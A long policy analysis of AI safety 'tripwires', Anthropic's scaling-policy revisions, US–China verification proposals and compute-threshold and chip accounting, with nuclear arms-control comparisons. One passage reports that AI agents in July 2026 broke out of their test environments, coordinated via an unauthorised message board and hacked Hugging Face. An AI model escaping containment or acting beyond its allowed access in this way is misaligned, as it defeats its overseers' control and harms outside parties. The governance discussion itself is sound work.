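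Simple tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but they can't confirm one. A model that can't answer textbook questions is very unlikely to be able to guide someone through making a weapon, but a model that can answer them may or may not be able to. A follow-up paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run within about a year. If a model passes even those, the developer should assume that it may well have the dangerous capability, since no better test is available to rule it out.

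Once a model reaches the tripwire, the developer may release it only in a form from which a determined attacker would reliably fail to get the advice, and must store the weights so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do this should not release the model or even keep a copy. In practice, it would have to pause further development at the first signs that its models were getting close to the tripwire, because if it waited for proof, it might already have a model it had promised not to store.

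Karnofsky reserves tripwires for dangers that would be very costly and hard to prevent. One criterion is a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, since banks could respond to early cases by improving their defences before losses became that large. The provisional list has six capabilities: two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern hacking, one is mass persuasion, and one is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research.

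Karnofsky acknowledges in his primer that the plan has limits. Testers can probably never rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, and companies are unlikely to keep voluntary promises indefinitely if a large commercial opportunity is at stake. He also suggests an escape clause that would let a developer drop its commitment if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model. This is sensible for a single company, but the tripwire may then stop working when competition is fiercest.

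### Intolerable risk and the companies' thresholds

The 2024 Seoul commitments are tripwires, though they resemble red lines and the Global Call cites them as evidence that AI companies accept the need for some. The companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Under this wording, a company may go on developing a dangerous model as long as it judges that its protections keep the remaining risk low enough. It has promised to stop only if no protections would be sufficient.

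Karnofsky's tripwires depend on what a model could do without protections, whereas the Seoul thresholds depend on the risk that remains once protections are in place. If a model could help a novice make a nerve agent but its filters stop nearly everyone who tries, it has reached Karnofsky's tripwire, yet its developer could still place it below the Seoul threshold. The Seoul approach is closer to what matters, because a capability harms people only if someone can use it. However, it requires the company to judge its own filters as well as its model. The companies agreed that "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, should have a say in setting the thresholds.

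The early company frameworks combined the two approaches in different ways. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed the company to release a model only if the risk after protections was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. Anthropic set fixed protections for each level of capability but left the higher levels largely undefined. Google DeepMind named the dangerous capabilities but didn't specify which protections each one required. Companies tend to write of "thresholds" or "critical capability levels" rather than "tripwires".

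### Anthropic's tripwire, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's 2023 policy is the clearest example of a tripwire in practice. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own protections, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

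The tripwire was triggered in May 2025, when Anthropic applied its third level of protection to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed it. Anthropic's policy required the stricter standard if the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, as *Activating ASL3 protections* explains. Karnofsky recommends this safety margin, which avoided a long argument about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

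Anthropic did not have to stop anything, because its protections were ready. It had begun preparing them before any of its released models needed them, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters, and the cost turned out to be reasonable. The episode is good evidence that a tripwire can make a company prepare for a danger in advance, but it gave no evidence that the company would pause if it were unprepared.

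On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the pause commitment, which it had never needed to use. Version 3.0 of the policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans include published safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

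The difference is greatest for the most advanced systems. One threshold in version 3.0 is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic recommends that developers of such a model make a strong argument that even users backed by powerful states could not use it to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, monitor its development work closely and publish what it finds, but it does not guarantee how safe the result would be.

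Anthropic's main reason is that one company's restraint may achieve little. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses influence. The company admits that "this situation has not yet arisen" but wants to be ready for it. In its announcement of version 3.0 (2026), Anthropic also complains of a political climate hostile to regulation, and notes that RAND, a research organisation, considers the strongest security standard for model weights "currently not possible".

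Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The image comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him up because he expects to want to steer towards the Sirens when he hears them sing. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard safety promises from any AI company as worthless.

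The argument about competitors is serious, and Karnofsky had anticipated it with his escape clause. But that clause would have kept the pause as the default, with an exception for when a reckless rival got close. Version 3.0 reverses this by committing Anthropic to its stricter recommendations only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them too. A company can rarely be confident of that about its rivals, so the stricter commitments will rarely apply.

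### Can anyone see the crossing, and will anyone respond?

Schelling's kind of tripwire depends on an unmistakable event and a believable response. Soldiers in Berlin would have known immediately that the Soviet army was attacking them, but AI developers often can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold. In 2026 Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but it lacks strong evidence that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.

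A developer can deal with this uncertainty by responding early, as Anthropic did in 2025, but an early response does little to persuade anyone else. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would be a clear moment to ask governments and other companies to act. Instead, it found that its case was weak because it could report only that it was no longer sure it was below the threshold.

Even a dramatic event may not settle whether anyone has crossed a red line. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had built broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center on International Cooperation cites an account of this by the UN's scientific panel on AI. Under the Beijing statement, the answer would depend on whether the attack caused "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", which is open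 to argument. Türk's line is much simpler. According to Stanciuc, he told the Human Rights Council that AI which escapes its testing environment "is AI that is too powerful". By that definition, OpenAI's agents had crossed the line two months before he spoke, but his line had no consequence attached. Fifteen American state attorneys general did use their states' ordinary law to demand that evidence of the incident be preserved.

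Making the threatened response credible is harder. The threat in Berlin was believable because the American president would have been under enormous pressure to respond once soldiers had died. But in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), Dan Reiter and Paul Poast doubted that small garrisons deter much, because an attacker strong enough to win quickly may expect the other side to accept the result. An AI company faces a similar problem if a rival has already released a more dangerous model, because pausing its own work can't undo that release.

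In a company's framework, the same company usually trains the model, decides whether it has reached the threshold and pays for the response. The tripwire is meant to hold the company to its own commitment, rather than to deter an enemy as a garrison does, and commercial pressure to break that commitment will probably be strongest when it matters most. Such commitments can help, especially when other people know about them, and they did lead to the stronger protections of 2025. But the company can also revise them, and after February 2026 Anthropic's main penalty was bad publicity.

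A promise to pause would be more credible if the law required it, because a company that paused would not fall behind competitors under the same law. Companies could also make their commitments conditional on each other, as Anthropic now does, if they had a reliable way to check that everyone was keeping them. Karnofsky expected regulation and outside auditors to replace voluntary promises in time. California's SB 53 does this only in part, because developers still write the frameworks it enforces, including any promise to pause.

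### How nuclear are the two terms?

AI campaigners took the term "red line" from general diplomacy, and European rights groups contributed separately. The term has nuclear associations because of Iran, but no nuclear treaty gave it a technical meaning. The idea of a ban that states agree on in advance has nuclear precedents, and the Beijing scientists and the Global Call both cite them. But AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. The Global Call only proposes one, and the red lines with real penalties, those in the EU's AI Act, come from European regulation rather than arms control.

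"Tripwire" is a military word that became part of nuclear strategy, and Bostrom had already given it a meaning in AI before Karnofsky and others applied it to company policy. They kept the idea of a response fixed in advance but dropped the opponent it was supposed to deter. The term also came without the institutional backing it had in nuclear strategy. The Berlin garrison had a government and an alliance behind it, and withdrawing it would have alarmed every ally that relied on the same promise. A company can amend its own tripwires far more easily. Anthropic issued three further versions of its policy between the February change and the end of May.

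## Verification: checking that rules on AI are kept

Anthropic now promises to follow its strictest safety recommendations only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too, so it needs a way to check. Governments that want to limit AI by agreement also need a way to check on each other. Arms controllers call this checking *verification*. The IAEA's nuclear safeguards are one form of it, and Article III of the NPT gives verification as their purpose.

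### Two kinds of nuclear check, and a third for companies

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of work that nuclear specialists call "verification". The first is done by IAEA inspectors, who look inside a country to establish that its civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. The second is part of arms control, in which states agree to limit their weapons or tests and then check on each other. Arms-control checks have no standard form. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, each side's inspectors visited the other's missile sites. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, and its checks so far come from a network of about 300 remote sensor stations.

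Panda and McKeon write that AI writers who borrow from the nuclear field often "appear to flow freely between both" IAEA inspections and arms control between great powers. The difference matters because the two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, are recognised nuclear-weapon states, and the IAEA inspects only the facilities they offer. An "IAEA for AI" with a right to enter American and Chinese data centres would have a power over those countries that the IAEA has never had. The better precedent for checks between great powers is the INF Treaty, under which each side let inspectors in because it got the same access in return.

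The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which suggests a body modelled on the IAEA, mostly refers to IAEA-style checks when it discusses verification. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose something closer to arms control. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training, and verification would be central because the members wouldn't trust each other. But their method is to track chips, much as the IAEA tracks uranium. Borrowing from both traditions is reasonable, as long as the author recognises that using the IAEA's method doesn't give a verifier the IAEA's legal powers.

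AI policy also has a third kind of check, the company audit, which owes more to accountancy than to nuclear policy. An outsider checks whether a company's claims about its own models are true. The outside evaluators in the European code do this, and so would the auditors that six companies have agreed to hire under the White House Accord. The people working on these different kinds of checks overlap. For example, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, has contributors from a centre for nonproliferation studies and from an institute that promotes audits of AI companies.

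In a June 2026 report on AI that builds its own successors, Anthropic proposed a system in which frontier developers could "verify that others globally have stopped or slowed", according to Goldstein in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Private companies in rival countries would check on each other. No nuclear treaty worked that way, and it's hard to see how this system could work without both governments' permission.

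### The nuclear record, and layers of checks

Baker reviewed the record of nuclear verification and found no known major failures in the strongest systems. Those systems detected all of the few known attempts at serious violations, such as developing a banned type of missile. Earlier and weaker systems failed, most famously in Iraq. The record is slightly biased in verification's favor because it would omit any violation that nobody noticed, but it suggests that determined governments struggle to cheat a good system.

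All the strong verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's inspections covered only research reactors before they extended to every nuclear facility in a state, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Nearly every state has also disclosed where its civilian nuclear facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Disclosing the location of a data centre seems a modest request by comparison. Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting large AI data centres at or below what states already accept for nuclear inspections.

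*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Baker and several co-authors, describes six layers of possible checks. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. The layers are largely independent, so anyone breaking the rules would have to defeat all of them.

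If the six layers were independent and each had an even chance of catching a violation, one violation in 64 would get past them all, on average ((½)⁶). But if a government found one trick that disabled all three technical layers, only the three human ones would remain, and one in eight would get through. Nobody knows the real odds, because many of the devices do not exist yet or have had no serious testing.

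### Turning an aim into a claim someone can check

If two governments agreed not to race ahead of each other in secret, no inspector could check that agreement as worded. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers for the Safe AI Forum, examines how such goals can become "concrete, checkable claims".

Negotiators would first pick an activity on which secret AI progress probably depends, such as training large models. They would then choose something to measure, such as the number of arithmetic operations, and a threshold, perhaps 10²⁶. Next they would decide what a country must do above the threshold, which might be to declare the training run 30 days before it starts. Inspectors could then find evidence against a specific claim, that no data centre in either country has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without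 declaring it 30 days ahead.

Baker gives two examples of rules that states might want to verify, and the same procedure works for them.

| Aim | Checkable claim | Evidence an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|
| No secret race | Each country declares every training run above 10²⁶ operations in advance | Records of chip use, compared with a list of chips |
| No runaway growth in hacking ability | Developers stop training a model once it reaches a set score on an agreed test | Test results, and proof that the developer tested the model it was training |
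| Fewer accidents with autonomous weapons | Large models in such weapons have gone through specified training against unintended behaviour | Training records, which armed forces would be reluctant to show |

Definitions are surprisingly troublesome here, and Panda and McKeon seem right to call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)". If a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, saves the weights, and resumes a month later for another 6 × 10²⁵, this could count as one run above the threshold or two below it. The drafters would have to count every operation that contributed to the final weights, including those in earlier versions, and then decide whether to count the computation of a larger model whose answers the company used as training data.

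Verifying that a lab stayed within a computing limit also doesn't establish that it has not developed a dangerous capability. A lab with better algorithms might reach one with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and an inspector would correctly report that it had broken no rule.

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary ways to check a claim, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. For the undeclared run, oversight could mean inspectors visiting the data centre, reading its records and interviewing staff. A cryptographic proof could show that the centre's total is genuine and below 10²⁶ without revealing what it was training. Infrastructure could mean chips, network equipment or a power supply that record their own use. Each method has a weakness that another might cover. Staff can lie to an inspector, a proof about one data centre doesn't cover a second, undeclared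 one, and an owner can tamper with a meter. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

### Daley's case: declaring large training runs

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) analyzes an agreement much like the one above. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips, and let the other side monitor it. Each country would get warning of the other's large runs, but neither would have to limit its AI development. Daley concedes that this is a weaker bargain than a cap.

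In outline, each country would pass a law requiring its AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep records of chip use in a form that shows any tampering. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If it found a discrepancy, it would ask for *managed access*, a visit under agreed restrictions. The governments would also decide beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

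The speed of detection also matters. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. If the secretariat received its records once a month, it might learn about a secret training run only after the model was finished.

Daley acknowledges that the deal makes sense only if both countries expect a small lead to be temporary. If the leading country believes being first would give it a lasting advantage, it has no reason to warn anyone, and no monitoring technology will change that.

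### Assurance against secrets

Governments that want a deal on AI may still be unable to agree on how to verify it. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side also exposes the other's weaknesses.

The records in Daley's case show how this might happen. If each data centre reported only the total number of operations its chips performed in a month, it would give away very little. But a company could pass off a secret training run as a busy month, because the same chips answer customers' questions. The secretariat might therefore ask which chips were working together, for how long, and how much data passed between them. Large training runs connect thousands of chips for weeks, so these details would expose most disguised runs. A rival could also learn from them how big the next model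 is, when it is likely to be ready, and perhaps something about its design.

Daley notes that improved AI analysis would find more violations in the same records, but would also extract more secrets from them. If the two sides respond by sharing less, uncertainty returns, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use it to demand more intrusive checks. Sealed processors could ease the problem by proving what they have computed without revealing how, but both governments would have to trust the processors.

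Daley compares this with the negotiations on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Scientists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, but the Americans wanted seven. Inspectors could use these visits to catch secret tests, but also to spy.

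Neither number came from the science, and a hypothetical example helps explain why neither could have. Suppose that 70 ambiguous tremors occur in a year and inspectors choose among them at random. If one was a secret test, three visits would have about a 4% chance of finding it and seven visits a 10% chance. If ten were secret tests, three visits would have a 37% chance of finding at least one and seven visits a 68% chance. Seven visits are clearly better, but whether a 32% chance of missing an entire test programme is acceptable is a political judgement, as Daley says, and a seismologist can't settle it.

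The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only category that required inspection visits, and both countries kept testing underground for nearly three decades.

An AI agreement would need a similar number, such as how many times a year the secretariat may demand to enter a data centre. If negotiators couldn't agree on it, they might again limit only what they can monitor from a distance. That could mean covering only the largest data centres, which would push secret work into smaller or hidden ones.

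### "Count-and-cap" and a general-purpose technology

In a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that none of this can work. Arms control, they say, has a "count-and-cap" logic that suits weapons. Inspectors count missiles and check that the number stays below a ceiling. AI is a general-purpose capability, and on a single day the same model might do a lawyer's paperwork, help a fraudster with phishing emails and assist a protein designer, with "no inspectable change in inventory". (According to a note at the end, Claude wrote most of the section that contains this argument, and the two authors edited it.)

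This is a good objection to an agreement about how people *use* AI. It is much weaker against Daley's case, which relies on counting computation during training and does not require knowing what the model will do afterwards. Dodge and Hochberg anticipate this case, arguing that computing time, weights and engineering talent are all unsuited to inspections or ceilings. But they prefer strict export controls on chips, covering cloud access and chips already abroad. To enforce those controls, American officials would have to find out where the chips are and who is using them without China's cooperation, which would be no easier than monitoring chips under a treaty.

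Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China would cheat. They expect American courts to enforce an agreement at home while China ignores it, and they cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. By their own account, however, other countries knew about Germany's violations and lacked the will to respond, a failure of enforcement that better inspectors would not have prevented. The INF Treaty ended in a similar way. The United States concluded that Russia had built a banned missile, Russia denied it, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Baker's encouraging record of detection and Dodge and Hochberg's discouraging record of compliance can both be accurate, because governments still have to decide how to respond to the violations they detect.

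People who favour checks on AI also have doubts about the nuclear comparison. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 scholarly works that explicitly draw on the nuclear field, so the comparison is popular among researchers. But Horowitz and Kahn, in *AI Frontiers*, think it is conceptually flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology, and Dodge and Hochberg take a similar view. Panda and Chris LaRoche published a 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* on the trouble with the analogy. Yet Panda and McKeon present verification as one area where the "otherwise troubled" comparison is still useful. They argue that good technical work on AI may be hard to turn into a diplomatic agreement and a durable institution, a problem familiar in the nuclear field.

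### Is there enough time?

The biggest practical difficulty with Anthropic's proposal is lack of time, as the company itself points out. Its June 2026 report cites the INF Treaty as proof that verification is possible, but says that "those regimes took decades to build both the infrastructure and the trust" and that AI doesn't allow that long. Goldstein, who wrote about the report for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Anthropic still understated the obstacles. The report's discussion of verification never uses the word "China".

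The history supports Anthropic's pessimism. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, but they argued for years about how to measure an explosion from far away. In 1988 they finally ran two Joint Verification Experiments, in which each country's scientists measured a test at the other's site. The treaty came into force in 1990, sixteen years after the two countries signed it.

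Some of that delay was avoidable, though. Panda and McKeon argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and they advise preparing the technical work even while an agreement looks unlikely. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, puts more emphasis on the technology, saying it made "extraordinary international coordination" possible. The test-ban experiments suggest that technical and political progress depend on each other, since scientists could settle the dispute about measurement only after their governments had let them in. If the tools for verifying AI agreements are ready when a political opening comes, negotiators could avoid the years of development that nuclear verification required. Building trust would still take time, though negotiators could perhaps start with an agreement so limited that it needs little trust.

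Anthropic also says that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Daley is more optimistic, because data centres and their power supplies are large and visible. The two views are compatible, because an analyst can tell what a silo is for from a satellite photograph, whereas a large computing cluster, as Robichaud pointed out, is easier to find than to judge.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

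China and the United States have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to verify anything. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the talks to the May 2026 summit in Beijing. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States at first issued no matching statement.

Both sides confirmed it in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that, besides the incident channel, they agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) notes that neither the dialogue nor the channel has any means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan therefore classes them as *confidence-building measures*, voluntary steps that make rivals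 more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

The plans for November were somewhat more concrete. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue in November will discuss"), Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described three possible topics. The two sides could define and grade serious risks, settle the rules for reporting incidents, and involve more countries. It said the reporting rules should cover which events a country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. Shortly before Trump's trip to Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would also share testing methods in the dialogue.

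A duty to report incidents is a useful start, but compliance can be verified only if someone can discover the incidents a country doesn't report. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the victim was an outside company that could raise the alarm. If agents escaped from a test environment but got no further than their developer's own computers, a foreign government would probably never hear of it.

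Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is much broader than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is harder to check than anything in Daley's case. The two governments would have to define a "major" operation and decide whether an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds is "involved". Even then, the evidence would be in military systems that neither would open to the other, and Bessent's account includes no method of checking.

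Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the next round as due in November. In this opinion piece, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries turn to what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would be easier to verify than rules on military decisions, because companies can show outsiders their test results more easily than armies can show their command systems.

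### Calls for research

Most detailed work on verification consists of recommendations to governments rather than promises by them. In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, responded with 23 proposals, several of which concern verification. The institute wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to lead a consortium with industry that would build prototypes, provide hardware to test them on, and build one fully verifiable data centre. It also suggests using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

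The data centre is probably the most useful of these ideas. Engineers could run real training jobs there while another team tried to hide a forbidden one, which would give negotiators measured detection rates instead of the guesses behind "three" and "seven". For the results to persuade Beijing, Chinese engineers would need to take part or repeat the work at home, as Soviet scientists did with the test-ban measurements. Shih and colleagues likewise emphasise research that both countries can trust.

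IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to monitor foreign computing on their own, which requires no agreement. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union likewise relied on satellites, and presumably spies, to track each other's weapons under some of their nuclear treaties. Satellites could now find large data centres, so a modest agreement might start with what each side can already see.

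### How much came from arms control?

Engineers and lawyers used the word "verification" long before it appeared in AI policy. Chip designers verify a design before they manufacture it, and computer scientists verify a program by proving mathematically that it meets its specification. Biden's 2023 order used the word in similarly technical senses. But in the proposals for international agreements, the word plainly comes from arms control, and arms controllers helped write some of the proposals.

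These proposals borrow the concept of verification more fully than AI policy has borrowed any other concept in this vocabulary. Daley's case has declarations, records, visits and an agreed definition of a breach, all with close nuclear equivalents. But it has no equivalent of a missile, which an inspector can count without learning how it works.

None of the proposed institutions, including Daley's joint secretariat and the Global Call's international agency, has been created, and the 2026 dialogue between the United States and China gives neither country a right to inspect anything. The checks companies have accepted are audits and outside evaluations, whose methods come from accountancy and software testing.

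## Material accounting: counting chips and computation

Inspectors can't count plutonium as they would missiles, because in a processing plant it may be dissolved in acid, pressed into pellets or stuck inside a pipe. The IAEA instead checks it by *material accounting*, measuring stocks and flows so that a loss shows up as a discrepancy in the records. Several AI proposals would count chips in much the same way, and under three well-known legal texts, whether a developer has extra duties depends on the amount of computation that goes into its model. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium, but computation is much harder.

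### How the nuclear books balance

The operator of a nuclear plant keeps a ledger for each area of the site. At the end of a set period, staff measure everything in the area and compare it with the ledger:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a storage facility starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 30 kg. The books show 120 kg. If staff find only 118 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for.

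Whether a gap in the accounts is alarming depends on the form of the material. The US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Material unaccounted for* distinguishes areas that hold separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, from areas that handle material in bulk. For separate items, the gap should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. For powders and liquids, a gap is normal because no scale or chemical test is perfect and some material stays behind in the equipment.

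The IAEA uses the *significant quantity* to decide how small a loss its inspectors should try to detect. It defines this as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". That amount is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for material lost in making the bomb. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, disputed them in 1995, arguing that a skilled designer needs far less and that the IAEA should cut the plutonium figure to about one kilogram.

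### What a 1% error can hide

A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A thief who took enough for a bomb would leave a much smaller gap than ordinary measurement error does.

This falls far short of the target. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, errors follow a bell curve, and inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, a theft would have to be about 3.3 times the standard deviation, or 263 kg, for them to have a 95% chance of noticing it. To catch a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence, the plant would have to measure its plutonium to within about 0.03%.

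Calculating the material balance every month makes a sudden theft easier to detect. Each balance then covers about 667 kg, so a 1% error is under 7 kg and the loss of several bombs' worth at once would stand out. But a thief who took two-thirds of a kilogram each month would still have a significant quantity by the end of the year. The IAEA calls sudden theft "abrupt diversion" and gradual theft "protracted diversion", and its list of concealment methods includes hiding a theft inside the expected gap. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras.

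### Training thresholds in law

The best-known numbers in AI law are amounts of training computation.

| Text | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the European Commission, then duties to test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Reports to the US government | Revoked in January 2025 |
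| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Published safety information, and a safety framework if the developer's revenue is above $500 million a year | In force |

AI compute thresholds resemble the IAEA's significant quantities, but they determine which developers a law covers. IAEA inspectors use the significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kg, to decide how precise their checks must be, and states must account for far smaller amounts. An AI developer whose largest model used 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53, so it has no obligations under that law, and no state official adds up its smaller training runs.

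None of the three texts sets up a balance either. Accounting needs two figures from different sources, one from the books and one from a physical check, because a loss shows up as a gap between them. Here the developer calculates a single figure and compares it with the threshold. The threshold is more like the income above which someone has to file a tax return. It determines which developers must do the paperwork, but doesn't limit how large a model they may train afterwards.

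In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) defend a compute threshold as an indirect but practical sign of risk. It is objective, and regulators can apply it before anyone has discovered what the model can do, whereas tests of dangerous abilities find only the dangers that testers thought to look for. An indirect sign is adequate for reporting requirements, but the group, which includes a member of the campaign PauseAI, wants more than reports. It proposes making the threshold a ceiling, enforced by chips that stop after a set number of operations and by a global register of chip owners.

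### Where the numbers came from

The thresholds owe much more to research on AI than to the IAEA. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that language models get better at predicting text in a smooth and predictable way as developers increase the computation, the data and the size of the model. If capability rises with computation, a lawmaker can use computation as a rough measure of capability. The same line of research provides a simple way to estimate it:

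training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. A model with a trillion parameters reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Unlike the operator of a plutonium plant, a developer can therefore estimate the total before training starts, without measuring anything.

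The choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ probably depended on which models regulators wanted to cover. Outside estimates in 2023 put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10²⁵. The European threshold is half that and the American one is five times it, so Europe's rules would cover models that already existed, while Biden's order would mostly apply to the next generation. Neither threshold is known to mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous, whereas 8 kg of plutonium is an estimate of the amount needed to build a bomb.

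Limits on AI computation have one real nuclear precedent, though it has nothing to do with accounting. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of fast computers, partly because foreign weapons laboratories could use them to simulate nuclear explosions. Those rules limited a machine's speed rather than the total work it did, so their closest successor in Biden's order is the reporting rule for clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second. Officials had to keep raising the old limits as ordinary business computers caught up.

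### Chips as the material to count

A chip can have a serial number, which makes it an item in the nuclear sense. Suppose a register shows 10,000 controlled chips in a country at the start of the year. Another 2,000 arrive and 500 leave with permission, so inspectors should find 11,500. If they find 11,200, measurement error cannot explain the gap, and the serial numbers show which 300 chips are missing.

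In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues give four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large data centres can be detected, governments can deny people access to chips because chips are physical goods, chips and their output can be measured, and only a few companies can make the best chips. All four reasons broadly apply to enriched uranium too. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that better algorithms and small specialised models could let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less computing power, which would weaken any control based on it.

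The comparison with uranium also fails in other ways. A reactor uses up its fuel, but a chip that has finished training one model can start on another the next day. Inspectors can also collect traces of uranium on a cloth, whereas a chip leaves no such trace once it has been removed from a building. Accounting records therefore matter even more for chips, because inspectors have less physical evidence to correct them with.

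Current records of AI chips are poor. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "indisputable" that chips are reaching unauthorised countries, including China, but the amount is unknown. Material accounting requires a known opening stock, so a new register would have to start with future exports and treat the chips already abroad as a separate problem.

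### How a location check works

A register records where a chip should be. A trusted server can check the chip's actual location remotely by sending it a message and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A server in Kuala Lumpur would wait at least about 25 milliseconds for a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The chip signs the reply with a secret key, so the method fails if someone extracts the key and answers from a computer in the right place.

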